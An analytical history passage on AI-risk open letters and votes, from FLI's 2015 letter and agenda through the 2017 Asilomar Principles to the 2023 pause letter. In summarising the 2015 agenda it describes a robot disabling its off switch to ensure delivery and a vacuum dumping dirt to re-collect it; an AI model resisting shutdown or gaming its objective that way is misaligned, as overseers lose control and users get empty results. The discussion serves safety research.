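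The selection effect was now reversed. The funders already believed AI might be extremely dangerous, and three of the four speakers on the intelligence explosion had said so publicly. The participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also included economists, philosophers, a hedge fund partner and Google policy staff, so their agreement did not reflect the views of AI researchers alone.

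About 80 people came to the conference, according to *2015*, Conn's review of the year for FLI (Conn, 2015). Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, but by the end "essentially everyone had signed" an open letter calling for research. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that it had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments, and paused its inquiry to attend the conference.

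It is hard for outsiders to know what produced such agreement in San Juan, because FLI invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. These rules probably made people more candid. Some participants may have changed their minds, but others may already have agreed with the letter, which was mild enough to make this likely.

### The open letter and the attached agenda

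FLI released the letter on 11 January, with more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as its first signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). AAAI later reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The count on FLI's website eventually passed 11,000. But anyone could sign online, as the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) noted, so the total is not a count of experts, and the individual names are more informative.

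The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long, and much of it is about progress and benefits. The signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited the 2008–2009 panel as a forerunner. The letter contains nothing about superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and the Georgia newsletter called it "rather modest".

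FLI put the detail in a separate twelve-page document, which probably made the letter much easier to sign. Signatories had to accept only that such research was timely and that there were concrete ways to start. They did not have to endorse every project in the document, since these were only examples. A researcher who thought superintelligence was a waste of time could still sign in support of safer driverless cars.

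Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the agenda as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, was FLI's president. Horvitz, Selman and the president of AAAI, Tom Dietterich, were among the many who commented on drafts. Russell and colleagues posed some questions for economists and lawyers, then divided the technical work into four parts and gave near-term and long-term problems for each.

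For verification, which the 2009 panel had also wanted, their question was "Did I build the system right?" A formal proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Their example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a precise specification. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in. A system that rewrites itself is harder still, because it would need to establish that its successor is trustworthy. Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a powerful formal system from doing this in the obvious way for another system as strong as itself.

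Validity is about whether a system that meets its requirements also does what people want: "Did I build the right system?" A system can fail this test because the assumptions φ are false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again. After ten rounds with one kilogram of dirt, it has collected ten kilograms, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first. The designer should have required a clean floor. A proof that the robot satisfies ψ would not reveal the mistake, because the robot does satisfy ψ and nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to compare ψ with. For more general systems, Russell and colleagues suggested research on machines that infer what people want by observing their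 behavior.

Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system. They cited Heartbleed, which had recently exposed data on a large share of the world's web servers, as the kind of flaw that better-verified software could make rarer. In the long term they also wanted work on "containers" to hold an AI system whose behaviour nobody yet trusted, which would mean planning for attacks from inside as well.

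Control concerns what people can do once a system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The near-term example was a car that must hand over safely to its driver. The long-term problem was the tendency of AI systems to protect themselves, which Steve Omohundro had predicted in 2008. If a robot must deliver a parcel and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. A robot whose only goal is delivery will therefore disable it. Russell and colleagues called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist people's attempts to stop or change them.

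### The evidence behind the agenda

Russell and colleagues could cite working software and known failures for the near-term problems, but for the long-term ones they mostly cited theoretical arguments, often introduced with "It has been argued". They reported no experiment in which a system had resisted being switched off, though they proposed looking for this behaviour in simple systems. They quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its request for more research, but left out its scepticism about a large-scale loss of control.

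They wrote that estimates of the chance of achieving human-level AI in the foreseeable future varied widely, but that few researchers would insist it was negligible, given how often experts had been wrong. They did not try to show that human-level AI was near. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". These examples are one-sided, since Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast was just as wrong in the other direction, but they support the modest point that eminent scientists can be badly mistaken about what is impossible.

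Russell and colleagues then compared research on robust AI to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. But a fire is a disaster in itself, whereas their "non-negligible" probability was the chance of building human-level AI, which might turn out well. The comparison also leaves out how much the research would reduce the danger. Research is worth funding if *p* × *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than its cost, where *p* is the chance of building such AI, *q* the chance that it then goes badly wrong, *r* the share of that danger the research would remove, and *L* the size of the loss. If *p* and *q* are each 10% and *r* is 1%, the research prevents one ten-thousandth of the loss on average, which is a bargain if the loss is civilisation. But if research done decades too early achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the money is wasted however large the loss. Many sceptics doubted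 that early work would help, and the examples of Rutherford and the Astronomer Royal do not address that doubt.

### What the signatories disagreed about

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had both argued for years that superintelligence might destroy humanity, signed the letter. Etzioni also signed. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted his view that the popular dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He later told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent.

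Yann LeCun's signature is the most striking. At a symposium in December 2015, he said he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine (Conn 2015, *The AI Wars*, written for FLI). This misses the argument in the agenda attached to the letter he had signed. The parcel robot protects itself, although nobody gave it that instinct, because it cannot deliver the parcel once it is off. LeCun might have given the serious answer that engineers would notice and fix the problem early, but he and Russell plainly disagreed about where the danger lay, and the letter did not require them to settle the disagreement.

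Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, spoke at the same symposium. He compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. He was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued for preparing early because the change could be so large. Conn concluded that the participants disagreed much more about when to start work on safety than about whether to do it. This understates their disagreement, because a person who would start in forty years wants quite different things from a funding agency today than a person who would start tomorrow.

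The signatories had agreed that some research should begin now, but not on how likely a catastrophe was, how much to spend, how to divide the money between driverless cars and superintelligence, or what to do if the research failed. The letter contains no request to slow AI down. When the head of a Washington think tank accused its supporters of Luddism, Russell and Tegmark replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that they wanted to ensure that AI research could continue. The 2015 signatures therefore could not be counted as support for the pause that FLI requested in 2023.

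### Complaints that the publicity exaggerated the risk

Much of the press reported the letter as a warning of doom. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a story for the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) wrote that experts were trying to stave off the worst "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people". The letter contains no such prediction. Popular Science accused journalists of lying about the letter and of quoting Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers, instead of people in the field.

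Selman agreed with the complaint. He told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as mortgage software that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He thought a runaway superintelligence was a subject for "a few people" to define and study. The coverage also alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, who said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

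Her reply is fair about the letter itself, and FLI's own announcement was restrained. But FLI had given a whole session to the intelligence explosion, and a few days after the letter Musk promised it $10 million for research, warning of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The journalists had misreported the letter, but they were right to think that some of the people behind it feared a catastrophe.

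AAAI's leaders, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), tried to restore some balance with a statement of their own, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They published it on 26 January, two weeks after both had signed the letter. They grouped the fear of an out-of-control superintelligence with the case of a driverless car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and runs over pedestrians on the way. In both, they wrote, people had failed to instruct the machine correctly. A user of the forum LessWrong, who reproduced the statement's main passage on the subject in a post, thought they were playing down the risk to humanity. However, Russell was also worried about badly specified goals, so Dietterich and Horvitz were closer to him on the cause of the danger than on its size.

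In 2016, Etzioni tried to settle the dispute with a survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that in March AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows a single question, asking when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, and that 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

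Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered the survey with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They added that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

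Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive does not measure how dangerous it would be. Their own figure is weaker than it looks, since "bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. Their alternative headline would also have needed a caveat, because 60 of the 193 Fellows said that superintelligence would come and 113 did not answer, so the share of all Fellows who expected it could have been anywhere from 31% to 90%. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

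## The vote on the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Oren Etzioni, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who had argued in print a few months earlier about what AI experts believed, all attended. FLI asked the participants to vote on individual statements, a method that had not been used for the AAAI panel or the 2015 letter, and kept those that at least 90% supported. The 23 statements that passed became the Asilomar AI Principles.

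### The participants

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the conference programme and lists 156 participants, though the list omits at least one speaker, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. FLI first held a two-day workshop for researchers it had funded. The main conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunchtime on Sunday. Friday's sessions were mostly about economics, Saturday's about human-level AI and superintelligence, and Sunday's about law, policy and ethics. The sponsors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

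People from both sides of the 2009 argument attended. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, sat on the organising committee, and eight of the panel's members came, including Selman, Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Tom Dietterich. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, who had not been on the panel, also came. Ray Kurzweil, whom the chairs had cited in 2009 as an example of an extreme view, gave one of the main talks on human-level AI. At the workshop, a panel debated whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Some of the 2009 panellists had wanted researchers to draw a similar distinction.

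FLI had chosen all the participants, however, and 25 of them spoke at the workshop as winners of its grants. About one participant in six therefore had a professional stake in the subject. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni, who all thought the fear of superintelligence was overdone or premature, also attended, but the conference was still a poor sample of the profession.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by a psychiatrist whom FLI had invited, recalls a popular talk about breaking the taboo on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoc who studied the subject in secret so that his professor would not find out, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. At Asilomar, researchers heard eminent colleagues call for an end to this secrecy and saw the audience applaud. The blogger thought this did a great job of convincing everyone that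 they all agreed on the value of the research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". After two days of this, people may have voted partly for what they thought their colleagues believed.

### How FLI drafted the list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the meeting's purpose as finding the AI community's shared vision ("should it exist") for AI. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list significantly.

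At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. They wrote several new principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version. The final list consists of the versions that at least 90% of them supported.

The small groups worked in different ways. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated the Slate Star Codex blogger's table, explaining the moral idea behind each suggestion and then leading the group to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". Friends at other tables told the blogger that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very invested in it, and his girlfriend reported that some tables nearly came to blows. He found this funny because he thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". Given how heated the arguments were, some of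 the drafts were probably more contentious than the final versions.

FLI's account omits those drafts, the number of people who answered the final survey, and the number who supported each principle. If all 156 people on Conn's list answered, a principle needed 141 votes and could have had up to 15 opponents. If only 100 answered, 90 votes were enough, which is 58% of the people on the list. The failed wordings would be even more useful, because a statement such as "Superintelligence is possible" could have received 80% support and been dropped without any published record.

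Voting on competing versions under a high threshold also favours vague ones. Suppose one proposal is that developers must prove a system safe before releasing it, and another is that systems should be safe. The first might get 60% and the second 97%, so only the vague one would be adopted. The participants adopted a safety principle under which systems should be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The last four words let a developer decide that verification is not feasible. They look like a concession made to win somebody's vote, although without the drafts this is a guess.

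### The long-term principles

The Future of Life Institute divides the principles into three groups. Five are about research, including the aim of creating beneficial intelligence and a call for teams not to cut corners on safety to win a race. Thirteen are about ethics and values, such as privacy, the sharing of economic gains, people's control over which decisions they delegate, and the avoidance of an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five are about longer-term issues.

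The long-term principles include several terms that FLI had kept out of its 2015 letter, such as "superintelligence" and "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future). In two years, researchers had become much more willing to sign statements that used these terms. But the principles containing them are worded cautiously, and a sceptic could accept nearly all of them.

The Capability Caution principle reads "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ...". At least 90% of the participants therefore agreed that there was no consensus, and that this was a reason for caution. But the principle covers only assumptions about upper limits. It rules out claiming that AI will never write a great novel, but not that AI will certainly write better than every novelist by 2030, although there was no consensus on that either.

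If disagreement were the only reason for caution, the principle would have covered both claims, so its unstated premise must be that underestimating AI is the more dangerous mistake. This is a reasonable way to plan. If engineers cannot agree on whether a river can rise above five metres, a town may waste some money by building a six-metre wall, but it risks a flood if it stops at five. However, the town could have spent the extra money on its hospital, and the principle does not address that trade-off.

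Roman Yampolskiy, who later criticised the 2009 panel, signed the principles and defended this one by analogy with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. He told the Future of Life Institute that "we should assume that AI will become maximally capable". This goes well beyond the text, which only advises against assuming a ceiling. Gizmodo went further still, paraphrasing the principle as a warning never, ever to underestimate artificial superintelligence.

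In 2009, the chairs of the AAAI panel had taken the lack of evidence for radical outcomes as reassuring, and wanted the public to hear that such outcomes were unlikely. The 2017 voters instead treated the lack of agreement as a reason not to rule anything out, which moved the burden of proof onto anyone offering reassurance. A member of the 2009 panel could fairly reply that calling an outcome unlikely is not a strong assumption about upper limits. That argument would be harder for the 2016 Stanford study panel to make, since it had written that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible.

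Between 2009 and 2017, the position that a group of prominent AI researchers was willing to take in public, despite their differing private estimates, clearly changed. The two texts don't show whether expert opinion also moved from doubt to concern, because neither contains a probability. Both would still be accurate if most of the 2009 panellists and most of the 2017 voters had put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5%, and Selman could have agreed with both without changing his mind.

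Under the Importance principle, advanced AI might profoundly change life on Earth, and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Only someone who thought such a change impossible would reject the principle. FLI quoted it in the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

The principle on risks is more demanding. It requires planning and mitigation for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to "their expected impact", which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the list, worried that very large losses would "break the math". He gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but has a probability of only 0.000001%. If it would kill all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss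 is 75 lives, which justifies a modest effort. If it would also prevent the births of a quadrillion future people, and these count equally, the expected loss is about ten million lives. Two signatories could therefore agree on the probability of a catastrophe but differ more than a hundred-thousandfold over what response is proportionate, and one who put the probability at zero could sign without planning any response.

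Under the principle on recursive self-improvement, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is a stronger demand than the 2009 panel's call for research. But it applies only to systems capable of such rapid increases, and someone who thinks there will never be any can support it without giving anything up. The participants did not define "strict" or say who would impose the measures.

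The last principle, Common Good, allows people to develop superintelligence, provided it serves ethical ideals that most people share and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, as well as strong public support. The statement has since gathered 134,015 signatures. The 2017 principles had also cited a lack of consensus, but as a reason to keep an open mind about what AI could do.

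### What 90% support for each principle adds up to

FLI's threshold applied to each principle separately, so 90% of the participants did not necessarily accept the whole list. If 100 people voted and each of the 23 principles got exactly 90 votes, there would be ten "no" votes per principle and 230 in all. Depending on who cast them, the number of people who accepted every principle could be anywhere from 0 to 90.

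If the same ten of 100 voters reject every principle, the other 90 accept the whole list. If instead each voter has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each principle, about 9% of voters (0.9²³) accept all 23, and the average voter rejects 2.3. It is also possible that nobody accepts the whole list, because 230 "no" votes are enough for every voter to cast at least one.

| Pattern of dissent | Share accepting all 23 principles | Share accepting all 5 long-term principles |
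|---|---|---|
| The same people dissent every time | 90% | 90% |
| Dissent on each principle is independent | 9% | 59% |
| Dissent is spread as widely as possible | 0% | 50% |

The result for the long-term principles is stronger. Five principles with ten opponents each produce only 50 "no" votes, so at least half of the voters must have accepted all five. In general, if each of *n* principles is supported by a share *t* of voters, the share who accept all of them is at most *t* and at least 1 − *n*(1 − *t*), or zero if that is negative. To guarantee that a majority accepted all 23, FLI would have needed a threshold of about 98%.

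The share of voters who accepted every principle was probably well above 9%. Each principle needed at least 90% support, and many may have received more, though even 97% support for each would leave only about half the voters accepting all of them if dissent were independent. Dissent probably wasn't independent. Someone who thought superintelligence was a distraction would tend to object to several of the long-term principles, which would concentrate the "no" votes in fewer people. FLI could settle the question by publishing the anonymous ballots.

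### Signing with reservations

Some participants signed the principles despite doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, because he disliked the wording of many of the principles and thought the list failed to put the important ones first. He signed because he thought the spirit was right and it was important to move forward, even with an imperfect text.

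Weld agreed with Capability Caution because, as a scientist, he opposes unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him, because he took it to imply that AI might very soon become superhuman and that people needed to worry about this now. The principle gives no timetable, so its wording alone doesn't support that reading. However, Weld had attended the meeting and said that a number of people there did hold that view, so he knew how his fellow voters were likely to use the principle.

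He responded similarly to the principle on risks. "How could I disagree?" he asked, since nobody would advise ignoring the risks of a technology. Yet he was uneasy about what he saw as its premise, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He did not think people should spend much time worrying about that, and was far more concerned about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. He supported having some people work on the problems of AGI, as long as this did not distract from more urgent ones.

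He justified this order of priorities by arguing that the immediate danger of a system depends less on its intelligence than on its autonomy and what it has the power to do. A trading program at the firm Knight Capital was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go-playing system, but it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. This is a good argument for constraining simple systems today, but a weaker reason to neglect superintelligence, because companies would probably give a very capable system a great deal of autonomy and power.

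The signature count does not distinguish Weld, who thought Capability Caution bordered on alarmism, from Yampolskiy, who thought people should plan for maximally capable AI. Weld's reservations are public only because FLI, to its credit, interviewed him and published them. Nobody knows how many other signatories had similar reservations.

Some signatories wanted the principles to cover more. Francesca Rossi, who later became president of AAAI, told the Future of Life Institute that the principle on value alignment should apply to systems that advise a human decision-maker as well as highly autonomous ones. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected AI to bring profound change even before it became "advanced".

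Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, also had reservations, and he refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argued that the public could know how advanced AI was affecting people only if its owners disclosed each system's purpose and how it worked. The participants had called for explanations when a system causes harm or plays a part in a court's decision, which he considered much too narrow. He feared, for example, that companies would use talking machines to manipulate political opinion. He thought signing would mean accepting this omission. Weld and Hibbard both saw good intentions and poor wording, but only Weld became a supporter, so the total depends partly on how people feel about signing statements they half agree with.

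### Criticism of the process and the text

Hibbard also complained that FLI had not invited him, David Hanson or Ben Goertzel, who had all helped write an earlier article about transparency and could have argued for a stronger principle at the conference. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, objected more broadly that people who build and profit from a technology should not set the terms of society's debate about it. They pointed out that ordinary people could watch the talks afterwards but had no say in the agenda, and that well-known critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Safiya Noble were absent. In their view, FLI used the conference to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the far future should be a leading moral priority, at the expense of people whom automated systems already harm.

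Some of their details are wrong. They wrote that over 1,000 people attended, more than six times the number on Conn's list. They named Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI companies, among the absent, but she appears in the group photograph. So does Kate Crawford, another critic, who spoke on a panel about law. Existential risk also dominated the conference less than they suggested, since superintelligence had one afternoon of the main programme and economics had another. But like them, Weld thought the participants had spent too little time on nearer-term risks.

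Their main point holds despite these errors. People with an interest in AI's success, including executives from Google, DeepMind, Apple and OpenAI, helped to write rules for AI, and hardly anyone in the room represented those who would have to live with the results. The Slate Star Codex blogger also noted that the participants were mostly American and European, and that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. That is a serious weakness in a document with two principles against racing, because competitors in China and Russia had not agreed to them.

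Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Gizmodo that the organisers had wanted a very diverse group but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of those who build the systems. This is a decent reason to invite developers, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out. FLI returned to the question in a November 2017 podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, which included a discussion of how the public could have a say.

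Lin told Conn that "there is no AI community", only a patchwork of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no common training or licence. If he is right, any claim to represent the field is hard to support, because there is no membership roll to compare the participants against and "90% of AI experts" has no clear meaning.

Many people also thought the principles were vague. Hibbard asked how AI could conform to human values when people's values and interests conflict. Lin raised a similar objection to the word "beneficial", because a policy that benefits most people may hurt some. Weld observed that many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides. For example, the principle that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" is also good advice for pesticides, so it contains little that is specific to AI.

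Aguirre considered the vagueness of the call for "beneficial intelligence" a strength at such an early stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. This makes sense as a way to start a conversation, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a follow-up weekly series on individual principles. But it doesn't defend the vote, because if 90% of the participants supported a sentence that each of them interpreted differently, the vote measured how much they liked the sentence rather than how much they agreed with one another.

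Gizmodo noted that developers could also violate the principles without consequences and that there was no procedure for updating them. Lin replied that norms influence behaviour even without legal penalties, citing the United States, which had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but followed it anyway. That example became weaker in 2024, when the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine. Lin was gloomier in the interview with Conn, saying that if norms were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

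Weld thought the principle on arms races could not work even as a norm. A race takes at least two parties, and each can say it is only improving its own weapons and the other should relax. Neither has broken a rule that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", because the rule is not addressed to anyone.

### Signatures and California's endorsement

FLI put the principles online for anyone to sign. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 signatures, 880 of them from AI or robotics researchers. By June 2023 there were 5,720, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers. The researchers' share had fallen from about 38% to 31%, so the signatures became less of a guide to expert opinion as their number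 grew. People could sign only the complete set of principles, and later signatories could not change the wording.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) records 73 sponsors and passage by the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. Nobody voted against the resolution, and the Senate discussed it on the floor for five minutes.

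The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles did not establish enforceable policies or regulations. California's resolution did not bind anyone either. It shows that politicians found the principles easy to support, which is unsurprising because the text had already passed a 90% threshold among people who disagreed about many things.

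The principles returned to the legislature in June 2023, when another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution. The counts of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others come from its text, the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The resolution describes the 3,923 as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", but FLI calls them "others", and its form is open to the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) also describes the researchers more grandly, as "the world's leading AI researchers".

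The committee's staff wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although the principles do not mention corporate profits. They also wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of extinction, although the principle on risks explicitly covers existential risks. The Assembly passed the resolution 74–0 in August 2023. Nine days later, it was referred to a Senate committee, the last action listed in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023).

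## How professional societies answered the call for a pause in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, eight days earlier. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had told a critic in 2015 that they wanted AI research to continue, both signed the letter.

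The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not quickly agree. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling what they had already released. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

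To explain the urgency, FLI asked in its letter whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The main text does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* later reported that the letter had suggested superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". That fairly describes what FLI believed, but it goes beyond the text people signed.

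### The evidence and the appeal to Asilomar

FLI wrote that "extensive research" had shown the risks to be profound, and listed twelve works in a note. In their books, Nick Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark argue that very capable AI could escape human control, while other works deal with jobs or the harms of existing language models. Tegmark was FLI's president and Russell had advised on the draft, so the drafters were partly citing themselves. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but "shown" is too strong for arguments about systems that nobody had built.

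FLI supported the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" by citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 panel, co-wrote the Microsoft paper.

FLI also quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said this was not happening. The quotation is accurate, but the 2017 participants had voted on how much care advanced AI deserved, not on whether to stop training it. Their safety principle required systems to be verifiably safe only where "applicable and feasible". Safety beyond a reasonable doubt is a far stricter standard, and it might well have failed at Asilomar, where little more than a tenth of voters could block a sentence.

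The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that FLI staff had written the letter in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio. FLI did not hold a vote, and the other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for the new standard, citing as an example the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Those principles are not law, and they are much less strict than FLI's standard. Ordinary cars would meet the OECD's standard even though many thousands of people die in them every year, but it is hard to see how they could meet FLI's.

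The request was also imprecise. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This is workable, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders would have had to guess where to set the threshold.

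### False signatures and reluctant signatories

People got hold of the letter before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) meant to publish it and added false names. According to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the early list included Bill Gates, the rapper Ja Rule and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed that the Gates and Altman signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reported false signatures for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI then tightened its checks. It says it now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed.

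The pause letter had about 1,100 signatures on 29 March and 27,565 on 5 May, and now has 31,810. Anyone can sign, so the total, like the one in 2015, is not a count of experts. Even FLI's selection of prominent signatories includes a children's author and a professor of chemical engineering alongside John Hopfield and Andrew Barto, two pioneers of machine learning.

Genuine signatures were also hard to interpret. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of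 Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

Respondents said they signed the letter because they thought companies were moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Only about a quarter of the signatories contacted responded, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the proportions are uncertain. But every respondent agreed that the pace was wrong. The signatures are therefore decent evidence that many researchers were uneasy about the speed of development, but poor evidence that they supported the pause.

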